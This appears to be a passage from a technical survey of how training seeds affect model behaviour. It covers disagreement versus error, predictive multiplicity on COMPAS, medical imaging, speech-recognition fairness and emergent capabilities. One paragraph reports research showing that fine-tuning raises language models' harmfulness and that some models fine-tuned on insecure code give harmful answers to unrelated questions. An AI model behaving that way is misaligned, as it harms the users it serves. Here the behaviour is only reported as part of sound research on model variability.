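Two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement rate between neural networks was usually close to their error rate. They trained pairs of image classifiers on three collections of small images, with many different settings. When the two models differed only in their starting weights or the order of the data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

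For one network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement 30.7% when only the starting weights varied, and 33.5% and 30.2% when only the data order varied. Disagreement was also close to error for the classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, at 10.7% and about 10%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that the two figures are equal, on average over the family, if the family is class-wise calibrated, the property described in the previous section. With two possible answers, take all the cases on which a share $q$ of the models answers yes. Two independently drawn models disagree if the first answers yes and the second no, or the reverse, so their expected disagreement is

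$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

The previous section showed that the average error on these cases is also $2q(1-q)$. In a calibrated family, the right answers to these cases are yes and no in the same proportions as the models' answers, so on average a model differs from the right answer as often as it differs from another random model. This holds for every value of $q$, so expected disagreement equals expected error over the whole population.

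The equality holds only on average across cases. Suppose 80% of the models answer yes on each of 100 cases, and yes is right for 80 of them. The expected disagreement is 32% on every case. The error is 20% on the 80 cases where yes is right and 80% on the other 20, so the average error is $0.8 \times 20\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 32\%$. The equality therefore requires some cases that most models get wrong.

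The four classifiers have no such cases. On each point, three models are right and one is wrong, so if each model is equally likely, the expected error is 25% and the expected disagreement is 37.5%. The equality fails because this family is not calibrated, as the previous section noted.

If the equality held reliably, a developer could estimate a model's error without the right answers, by training a second model and counting disagreements. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. To know that the family is calibrated on new data, the developer needs the right answers for that data, and could then measure the error directly. They also argue that calibration is such a strong assumption that the result follows almost immediately. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the need for right answers, but suggest that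 developers may be able to assume calibration when the new cases resemble the training data.

Kirsch and Gal tested this with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included images with more disagreement, even when the images all came from the usual CIFAR-10 test set. It was worse still on a collection that added images from another source. However, the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. The relationship therefore seems more robust than the theory behind it, but it can still fail on unfamiliar data. When Jiang and colleagues tested models across photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, error roughly equalled disagreement for most combinations, but not for pretrained models tested on sketches after training on photographs.

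### A search for conflicting models

Marx and colleagues deliberately searched for disagreement among linear classifiers fitted to a version of COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, with 5,380 people. Their baseline had the lowest possible training error for a linear classifier, 32.7%, and they counted any other linear classifier within one percentage point of that error as equally good.

To compute ambiguity, they looked, for each person, for the most accurate linear classifier that gave that person the opposite prediction from the baseline. They counted the person as affected by the choice of model if that classifier's error was within the margin, and 44% of people were affected. To compute discrepancy, they searched for the classifier within the margin that disagreed with the baseline about the most people. It disagreed about just over 17% of them. For one person, they found a classifier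 that made the opposite prediction and had the same error rate as the baseline to one decimal place.

These figures are well below the bound on discrepancy, which is 66.4% ($2 \times 32.7\% + 1\%$). One of the conflicting classifiers had an error of 33.6% and changed 16.8% of the predictions. The formula above implies that it and the baseline both misclassified nearly 25% of the people, so it shared about three-quarters of the baseline's mistakes even though it was selected for its disagreement.

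Across eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also differed between groups. In a COMPAS dataset on violent crime, the choice of model affected the predictions for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

Marx and colleagues then tried a more ordinary method, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions, a common type of linear model, with different penalties on large weights. This gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the search. The search gives higher figures because it can include classifiers that no standard training method would return, and adding models to a set never lowers its ambiguity.

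A worst-case figure is appropriate if someone might choose a model to change particular decisions, or if a person wants to know whether any equally good model would have decided in their favour. But it overestimates how many decisions would change if the model were retrained with another seed.

Cooper and colleagues estimated self-consistency on COMPAS by training 101 random forests (collections of decision trees) on different resamplings of the data. About half the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning the forests split more evenly than about 82 to 18 on their cases. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so their predictions were close to a coin toss. These figures reflect more than the effect of the seed, since each forest also had different training data.

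### Medical images

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about seeds. The researchers trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, eye scans (OCT) and chest X-rays. They trained 50 models for each combination of dataset and architecture. Only the last layer's random starting weights varied among the 50. The other layers started with the same weights, from earlier training on ordinary photographs, and the researchers then trained the whole network.

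In the main experiment, with 1,000 models and four architectures, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Even so, the 50 models in a group did not always give an image the same diagnosis. The share of images on which they disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds.

The 50% figure is the share of patients whose diagnosis could depend on the seed, including many whose diagnosis a new seed probably wouldn't change. On average, two of those breast-ultrasound models disagreed on only 10.6% of images. If one seed in 100 gives a different answer for an image, two models have a 2% chance of disagreeing on it, but 50 models have a 39% chance of not all agreeing.

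For ResNet50, one of the four architectures, the published figures allow a comparison between average error and average disagreement:

| Images | Average error | Disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Abdominal CT | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Eye scans | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 16.1% | 10.0% |
| Chest X-ray | about 17% | 3.3% |

Lockfisch and colleagues cite the equality of disagreement and error to explain their results, but disagreement was lower than error on all five datasets, and much lower on X-rays. The networks' shared starting point may be part of the reason. Networks trained from scratch might disagree more.

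These models may also differ in quality. The test that failed to distinguish them checks whether the margins of uncertainty around their accuracies overlap, so it can miss real differences, especially on small test sets. The breast-ultrasound test set has only 156 images, and the accuracies of the ResNet50 models differed by up to 16 percentage points. A stricter test compares two models image by image. On abdominal CT scans, it found only 12.2% of the models of one architecture indistinguishable from the best of the 50. This probably exaggerates the differences, because the best of 50 models is likely to owe some of its score to luck. When the models were compared with the first one trained, 67.3% were indistinguishable from it. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect real differences in quality, but probably not most of it.

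Another experiment compared a smaller and a larger version of one architecture. The larger version was 4.4 points more accurate on both eye scans and breast ultrasounds, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points respectively. On the other three datasets, accuracy and the share were about the same for both versions. Greater accuracy, rather than size alone, seems to reduce disagreement, as the bound would suggest.

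Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, also found stable accuracy but unstable decisions, in networks trained from scratch. They trained groups of 100 models, varying the starting weights, the data order, dropout, or all three. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy within a group was at most half a percentage point. Yet the models within a few percentage points of the best were not unanimous on up to about 50% of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, that share was mostly below 20%.

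They also found that a larger set of equally good models does not necessarily disagree more. Varying the starting weights often left fewer models close to the best, but those models disagreed more than the larger sets produced by varying the data order or dropout.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is very common. If two models each approve 95% of applicants at random, they agree 90.5% of the time without having anything in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

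$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which the models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each model gives each answer. For the two models that approve at random, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.905, so kappa is 0.

Kappa measures agreement relative to chance rather than as a share of cases, so pairs with the same disagreement rate can have different kappas. Among the four classifiers, models a and b disagree on 50% of points, as do models b and c, but kappa is 0.2 for the first pair and −0.33 for the second. The second value is negative because models b and c both answer − for three-quarters of the points, so they would agree more often by chance than they actually do.

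In the ten-seed experiment from the first section, van der Wal and colleagues compared the seed-0 language model's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the other nine models of the same size. The models differed in both their starting weights and the composition of their training batches. Accuracy was stable, but kappa settled at about 0.5. If the questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

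Agreement between seeds (kappa) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Most of the improvement in accuracy came after step 1,000, so agreement fell while the models were improving. This may be because language models early in training rely mainly on word frequency, which any seed would pick up. The largest of these models has only 410 million weights, so the 0.5 figure may not apply to much larger ones.

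### Scores and sequences

Comparing only yes-or-no answers can make models look more different than they are. Most classifiers compute a score for each answer and output the one with the highest score. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) points out that one model may score "yes" at 0.49 and another at 0.51, so their answers differ even though their scores are almost the same.

Their alternative measures how widely equally good models' scores for a case are spread. With two possible answers, it ranges from 1, when every model gives the same scores, to 2, when one model is certain of yes and another is certain of no. If two models give scores of 0.49 and 0.51, it is about 1.0002. Separating near-ties from strong conflicts in this way may help someone decide which cases need a closer look. But if a bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the choice between those two models still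 determines whether the applicant gets the loan, so the disagreement rate remains the right measure of what happens to people.

When a model's output is a sequence, comparing its parts one at a time can miss important differences. Suppose two models forecast sales for the next three months and differ by ten units each month. They predict the same trend if one model's forecast is always higher, but they may predict opposite trends if the higher forecast alternates between them.

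*Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (Albini, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 neural forecasting architectures on 11 datasets. Models with nearly the same accuracy often produced very different forecasts, sometimes moving in opposite directions. Disagreement about whole paths was largely unrelated to disagreement at single points in time. The experiment doesn't measure the effect of a seed, since the models had different architectures, but it does mean that anyone comparing forecasts from different seeds should compare whole paths if a decision depends on the trend.

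### Unstable cases and shared mistakes

Disagreement is concentrated on some cases. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) suggests that the cases on which good models disagree may simply be difficult. The results on medical images partly support this, since the models agreed most on images that most of them diagnosed correctly. However, this pattern is partly true by definition, because models that answer a yes-or-no question correctly all give the same answer.

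Which cases the models disagree about also depends on the architecture. When Lockfisch and colleagues switched to the larger network on breast ultrasounds, about 22% of the images went from disputed to unanimous and about 9% went from unanimous to disputed. A list of disputed cases for one training procedure therefore can't be applied to another without checking.

Within one application, the list of cases on which equally good models disagree can still help predict which decisions a later update will change. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that these cases often included most of those whose predictions changed when a model was updated with new data. If an applicant is on the list today, a company has some reason to expect that the next update may reverse the applicant's prediction.

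Models that agree about a case can still all be wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes outliers whose labels none of the good models can predict correctly. When there are only two possible answers, every model gives the same wrong one, so comparing the models' answers doesn't reveal these outliers. The outliers can also make the models disagree about nearby cases, and the paper proposes correcting the outliers to reduce that disagreement.

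On the chest X-rays, two ResNet50 models were each wrong about 17% of the time but disagreed only 3.3% of the time, so they must have been wrong together about 15% of the time. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute this to systematic biases that the models share. The training labels may have contributed by teaching every model the same mistakes, since the researchers converted uncertain diagnoses to yes or no by a fixed rule for each condition. A hospital that used disagreement to estimate these models' error rate would have gotten about 3%, less than a fifth of the true rate.

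## When do equal test scores hide different behaviour?

Two speech recognisers that make the same number of mistakes may make them on different people. If both spread their mistakes evenly across speakers, no group has a reason to prefer one to the other. But if one makes most of its mistakes on older speakers and the other spreads them evenly, older speakers would be much better off with the second, and comparing overall error rates would not reveal this.

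The four linear classifiers, each wrong about a different group of points, are an extreme case. Suppose 70% of the points in a new population belong to group (1,1) and 10% to each of the other groups. Model a, which gets (1,1) wrong, is now right only 30% of the time, while the other three are right 90% of the time. If the training procedure returns each model equally often, the average accuracy is still 75%, but the standard deviation between seeds rises from zero to 26 percentage points.

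### Underspecified procedures

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. If these models behave differently under other conditions, training gives no reason to expect a model that behaves well, even if one exists and scores as well as any other.

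Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Let $N$ be the size of the population, $S$ the number of people who can still catch the disease, and $I$ the number infected. If $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ the average number of days a person stays infectious, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$ per day. We can estimate this growth rate from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. For example, the rate is 0.2 if $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also if $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But the share of people infected at the peak is $1 - (1 + \ln R)/R$, where $R = \beta D$, which gives 30% for the first pair of values and less than 5% for the second.

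When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data, equally good fits predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting guess for $D$. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using outside information, such as how long patients stay infectious.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives a similar example with photographs. If the training photographs show birds in nature and cars in cities, a model can label them correctly by recognising either the object or the background. Models using these two strategies would score the same on more photographs of this kind, but they would label a photograph of a bird in a street differently.

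Underspecification is related to predictive multiplicity, but that term refers to conflicting decisions on familiar kinds of case. Teney and colleagues define a degree of underspecification by what happens on unfamiliar ones. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models of a given type. Let $\mathcal{H}'$ be the largest collection of them that all have low error on the training and validation data, but of which any two give different answers to almost every unfamiliar case. The degree is then

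$$\frac{\text{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

where "vol" is the volume that a collection takes up in the space of possible models. Taken literally, the condition is too strict for yes-or-no tasks, because at least two of any three models must agree on each case. In practice, Teney and colleagues train several models with an added penalty that pushes them to rely on different features. If all of them still score well, the data left open which features to use.

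### Failures that every run shares

A model can also do badly under new conditions because the behaviour people want conflicts with a high score on the ordinary test, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so a model that ignored the ink would score worse on the test. Every seed should therefore produce a model that relies on ink and does badly on photographs without it.

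A failure is underspecified when a model could avoid it without scoring lower, but nothing in the training favours models that do. Models trained with different seeds then range from failing badly to not failing at all.

The right fix depends on the kind of failure. Retraining with a new seed won't fix a structural failure, which requires different data or a different objective. If the failure comes from underspecification, the developer can add a requirement that rules out the bad models, and this doesn't have to reduce accuracy. For example, one of D'Amour and colleagues' models predicted kidney injury from hospital records and relied partly on the time of day. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary data.

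Differences between seeds are evidence of underspecification, but a failure that appears with every seed tested is not necessarily structural. Model a fails on group (1,1), while models b, c and d have the same overall accuracy and get that group right. Suppose a procedure returns model a for 97 of every 100 seeds. Ten runs will all return model a about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}$), and a developer who sees all ten fail on group (1,1) might think the failure unavoidable. D'Amour and colleagues accept that varying only the seed underestimates how much a training procedure leaves undetermined.

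### Fifty image classifiers under stress

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train several models that differ only in the seed or another minor choice, and confirm their ordinary scores are nearly equal. They then compare the models on stress tests, which measure behaviour the ordinary test doesn't check. Some stress tests report results separately for each group, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as images from a new camera. A third kind changes one detail of an input and compares the outputs. For example, a language model might rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking".

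A difference between models on a stress test is strong evidence if it is large, the ordinary score doesn't predict it, and it is too systematic to be noise.

In one case study, they trained ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, 30 times from the same pretrained weights, with new seeds and three ways of setting the new layer's starting weights. They stress-tested the models on copies of the ordinary test images distorted at the strongest level, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

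| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The size of the test set can't explain the variation on pixelated images. If errors on the 50,000 images were independent, chance would give a standard deviation of at most 0.22 points, less than a tenth of the 2.4 points observed. Jordan later found the same pattern with 1,000 models tested on sketches.

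A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the distorted ones, and its accuracy on one distortion did not reliably predict its accuracy on another. With only 50 models, weak relationships could have gone undetected.

Pixelation also lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy from 76% to 20%. Most of the drop was therefore common to all seeds. Testing a single model would have revealed it, but not how much better or worse a model trained from another seed might perform.

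*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy on familiar data strongly predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data for a wide range of models. BiT's lead over ResNet-50 in every row of the table is consistent with this. But Miller and colleagues compared models of many kinds. Models that differ only in their seed have almost the same ordinary accuracy, so it can't explain much of the difference in how they handle distorted images. The relationship was also weaker for some artificial distortions and for a collection of tissue images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data and irrelevant features can even reverse it, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on unfamiliar data.

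### A shared fall with a different landing

Models often do worse under new conditions whichever seed they were trained with, but the size of the drop varies from seed to seed. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a model four times to grade eye damage from diabetes. They measured its agreement with specialists using a version of kappa that penalises large grading errors more than small ones. On test images from the same collection as the training data, agreement ranged only from 0.873 to 0.893. On 1,744 images from another collection, it averaged 0.410, with a standard deviation of 0.057.

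A hospital could have learned from any of the four models that the grader doesn't transfer well. The main model's share of detected cases that needed referral fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. Underspecification may not be the only cause, because specialists may have graded the two collections by somewhat different rules.

Safety tests of language models show a similar pattern. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs for each of several procedures, with the same data and settings but different seeds. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. For the most variable procedure, which used a model with about a billion weights, the harmfulness score after four passes through the data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

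Other safety failures are less consistent. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found that it appeared consistently across seeds in only two, both among the largest.

### Six versions of a speech recogniser

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) provide some of the most detailed evidence on groups of people in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They took a speech recogniser built on a language model with about two billion weights and fine-tuned it on 460 hours of clearly read audiobooks, using six different seeds. Every run began from identical weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout.

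A recogniser's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The gap between the best and worst of the six models was 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and 8.57 points on Common Voice, a varied collection of recordings. The model with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice, so a developer who picked the model with the best audiobook score would have chosen the worst one for the speakers in Common Voice.

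To compare demographic groups, Ginjala and colleagues used a collection called Fair-Speech. Their main measure was the normalised gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\max_g w_g - \min_g w_g}{W}$$

Here $w_g$ is the word error rate for group $g$ and $W$ is the overall rate. If the rate is 14% for the worst-served group, 8% for the best-served and 10% overall, the gap is 0.6.

They compared the seed's effect with that of compression, which is how much the recogniser condenses the sound before passing it to the language model. They trained models with three seeds at each of three compression levels, then calculated how much of the variation in the gap across the nine models was associated with each factor. For ethnicity, the seed accounted for 85.3% and compression for 8.3%. The rest came from particular combinations of the two.

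The answer depended on the choice of groups and the measure of the difference between them. Some rows in the table use the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's instead of the normalised gap.

| Groups compared by | Measure | Due to seed | Due to compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Normalised gap | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Ethnicity | Worst ÷ best | 53.2% | 40.6% |
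| First language | Worst ÷ best | 59.1% | 15.4% |
| Socioeconomic status | Worst ÷ best | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Gender | Normalised gap | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | Normalised gap | 4.9% | 90.8% |

The first row has the strongest statistical support, but it may overstate the seed's importance. Ginjala and colleagues picked that measure before seeing any results, but planned to keep it as the main one only if the seed's effect was large enough. On the other ethnicity measure, the seed's effect is larger than compression's by a much smaller margin. For gender and age, one model per compression level would have been a reasonable guide.

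The researchers also checked other explanations for the ethnicity result. After they adjusted for overall error rate, 81% of the gap's variance between seeds remained, so the variation did not arise mainly because some seeds produced worse recognisers. Turning off dropout left 78% of the gap's standard deviation between seeds. The most likely remaining cause is the order of the training data, as Ganesh and colleagues found for other classifiers in 2023. However, Ginjala and colleagues did not control for small differences in the computer's arithmetic.

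A larger test set would not have removed the variation between seeds. In a separate comparison of accents, increasing the number of recordings from 2,333 to 8,998 made the usual margin of uncertainty for a single model nine times narrower. That margin reflects only the choice of test recordings, and the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

A larger and more varied training set helped. With 960 hours, including harder recordings, the seed varied the results more than compression did in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. Quantity alone doesn't explain this, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech had increased the variation between seeds. Training for three passes through the 460 hours instead of one also increased it. At 960 hours, the ethnicity gap still varied slightly more with the seed than with compression, but the difference was too small to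 mean much.

### How large a difference needs to be

Suppose a company tests two speech recognisers, each trained once, and finds a smaller ethnicity gap in the second. To decide whether the second procedure is really fairer, it needs to know how far apart two models from the same procedure would typically be. If the gap has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across seeds, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. For a bell curve, 95% of such differences are smaller than

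$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$$

With 460 hours of data, $\sigma$ was 0.108 for the normalised ethnicity gap, so the minimum difference is 0.30. The company should not draw conclusions from a smaller one. The rule assumes that results across runs follow a bell curve, so it would mislead if the runs split into a good group and a bad one.

Training more seeds makes smaller differences detectable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each procedure needs about

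$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs. For the ratio of the worst to the best group's error rate by ethnicity, $\sigma$ was 0.278, so detecting a true difference of 0.5 takes five runs of each procedure. For accents it takes 94, a number that Ginjala and colleagues say means "more than anyone will train".

They warn that all these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they estimated $\sigma$ from six runs. Even if the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. The minimum difference could then be from about 0.2 to 0.7 instead of 0.30, and the number of runs needed could be from two to nearly 30 instead of five. That number also changes with the training data. With 960 hours of data, the minimum difference was still 0.28, but one run was enough for the comparison that had needed five.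 A company can use the method, but should estimate $\sigma$ for its own procedure instead of borrowing the 0.30.

### Proofs of robustness

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* found large differences in provable robustness between networks trained with different seeds. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read the handwritten digits of MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. For each network, they gave a verification program 100 test images and five minutes per image to try to prove that changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ would not change the network's answer.

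Their percentages count the successful proofs among the 100 images. A missing proof doesn't show that a small change would make the network misclassify an image, because the program may have run out of time. The figures therefore depend on both how robust a network is and how easy its robustness is to prove.

The variation was widest among the digit readers at $\varepsilon = 0.007$, where the program found proofs for 54.3 images on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 29 images between seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 percentage points. However, Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept the accuracies close together.

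The choice of $\varepsilon$ also makes the differences between seeds look dramatic. As $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.006 to 0.008, the average number of proofs fell from 81.6 to 22.3, or about 30 images for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 images therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, roughly a seventh, in the size of change for which the program could find proofs. But an engineer who needs proofs at 0.007 could still find one seed acceptable and another useless.

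The evidence from the Mars images is weaker. With a test set of 100 images, chance alone could give a standard deviation of up to 5 images if the results for different images were independent. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 images at five of the six values of $\varepsilon$. At the sixth it was 11.8, which is harder to explain by chance.

### Properties that barely vary

Many properties do not depend much on the seed. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models trained at small scale with three different seeds, across 34 grammatical patterns and 96 training configurations. It converts accuracy to a learning score from 0 to 1, with chance performance near 0. The best and worst seeds differed by at most 0.020 in half of the combinations of pattern and configuration, and by at most 0.160 in 90% of them. The few patterns with larger differences tended to be ones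 the models had learned less well.

A model can therefore represent its family on some properties but not others, and its ordinary score doesn't show which. To find out, a developer has to test each property on models from several seeds. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about musical performances on video. Models trained from three seeds had validation losses between 0.198 and 0.207, but their accuracies were 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%. The model with the lowest training loss had the lowest accuracy. Most of the difference in accuracy came from questions that required a comparison, on which one model scored about 76% and another 100%.

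## Is there an average or most typical model?

Even when models from different seeds behave differently, one of them might still be typical. "Typical" could mean having average results, having the most common results, or being the closest on average to all the other models. A developer could also take the answer that most models give in each case, instead of choosing a single model. If the models are much alike, these approaches give nearly the same result. Otherwise they can lead to different models, or to something the training procedure can't produce.

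### Averages that describe no model

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and to count, with 200 seeds at each model size for addition and 250 for counting. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for models that could add the longer numbers and one for models that mostly couldn't.

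If a share $p$ of the models succeeds with an average score of $s$, and the rest have an average score of $f$, then

$$\text{mean} = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Suppose successful models score 90% and failing ones 0%. If 45% of seeds succeed, the mean is 40.5%, a score that no model gets, and the most common score is 0%. If a slightly larger model succeeds with 55% of seeds, the mean rises only to 49.5%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%.

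The addition models followed this pattern. As they grew, their most common accuracy jumped at a particular size, while the mean rose more gradually. Researchers usually train one model at each size, and that model will probably fall in the larger cluster. When a skill seems to appear suddenly in large models, a minority of seeds may therefore have been able to learn it at smaller sizes, though no seed succeeded below some minimum size.

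In the counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes as models got wider because fewer of them succeeded, even though the successful ones kept improving.

To study a larger model without training it from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, and replaced part of its final layers with random values. They then trained it further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, producing 80 copies with different seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near 0% on the exam. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher.

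Guessing gives 25%, so the two clusters differ mainly in whether a model has learned to answer in the required format. If half the copies scored 0% and half 25%, the average of 12.5% would suggest a model that does worse than guessing, when half would be guessing and half would be giving no valid answer. The 80 copies also started with mostly the same weights, so they may vary less than models trained from scratch.

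### A finer measure doesn't merge the clusters

A long sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so small differences in per-digit accuracy can look large. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently, gets all 40 digits of an answer right 67% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets them all right only 1.5% of the time. Some researchers argue that many sudden jumps in ability come from measures like this and would disappear under a smoother measure.

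Zhao and colleagues therefore scored the addition models on a quantity that changes smoothly as a model improves. For each sum, they took the model's highest loss on any part of the answer, then averaged over all the sums. The scores still formed clusters. On the exam, the distribution of losses also had more than one peak when 10% of the training data were exam questions, and a statistical test rejected a single peak ($p < 0.001$). In some settings, weak models whose accuracies were all near zero still fell into separate groups by loss.

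By contrast, the training losses of 80 language models formed a single smooth, nearly symmetrical peak. A developer who looked only at that loss would see an obvious typical model and no sign of a split. The number of clusters in a family can thus depend on which behaviour someone measures.

### When more data or a larger model helps

With 10% exam questions, the copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about three times as many weights, all scored around the guessing level or above. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for space in a small model and that chance affects which ones it learns. A larger model has room for more skills, and more exam questions give the exam format an advantage. But the larger model also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not explain the whole difference.

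More capacity can also split a family of models into different groups. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but some of the other training sentences pushed models toward one rule or the other.

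On test sentences where the rules conflict, a model that always uses the correct rule scores 100% and one that always uses the simpler rule scores 0%. Among 80 models with three layers, the scores formed one cluster around 70%, so the average described a typical model fairly well. With six layers, most models scored 100% but some scored 0%. Each larger model applied one rule consistently, and the seed affected which one. Some models still learned the simpler rule even when every training sentence that could encourage a rule favoured the correct one. Extra capacity seems to help when some seeds fail to learn a skill, but it can't determine which rule a model learns when the data allow both.

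Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when it gains a skill. Standard language models contain many attention heads. For each word or symbol in a text, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier one, and these weights make up its attention pattern. The researchers examined Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

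In one task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training. The probability they assigned to the right answer rose abruptly, and at the same time some attention heads switched from spreading their weight almost evenly to a definite pattern, such as attending to the previous number.

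Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the patterns caused the improvement by copying them from the first saved version of a model that could do the task into the version saved just before it. Copying the patterns of up to 16 heads gave the earlier version most of the later one's performance, so the earlier version already had nearly everything else it needed.

This suggests that some clusters are temporary. If models trained from different seeds differ only in when they learn a pattern, they can form separate clusters at one point in training and a single cluster later. Larger models learned the patterns sooner, possibly because they have more heads that could learn them. But the tasks were simple, the models all had fewer than a billion weights, and the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the answer. More training also might not unite models that have settled on different rules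 of grammar.

### The most common outcome pattern

The most common result is at least one that some model produces. It is useful when results fall into a few groups, such as the two rules of grammar. But if a result is a model's full pattern of outcomes over thousands of cases, even the most common one may be too rare to be typical.

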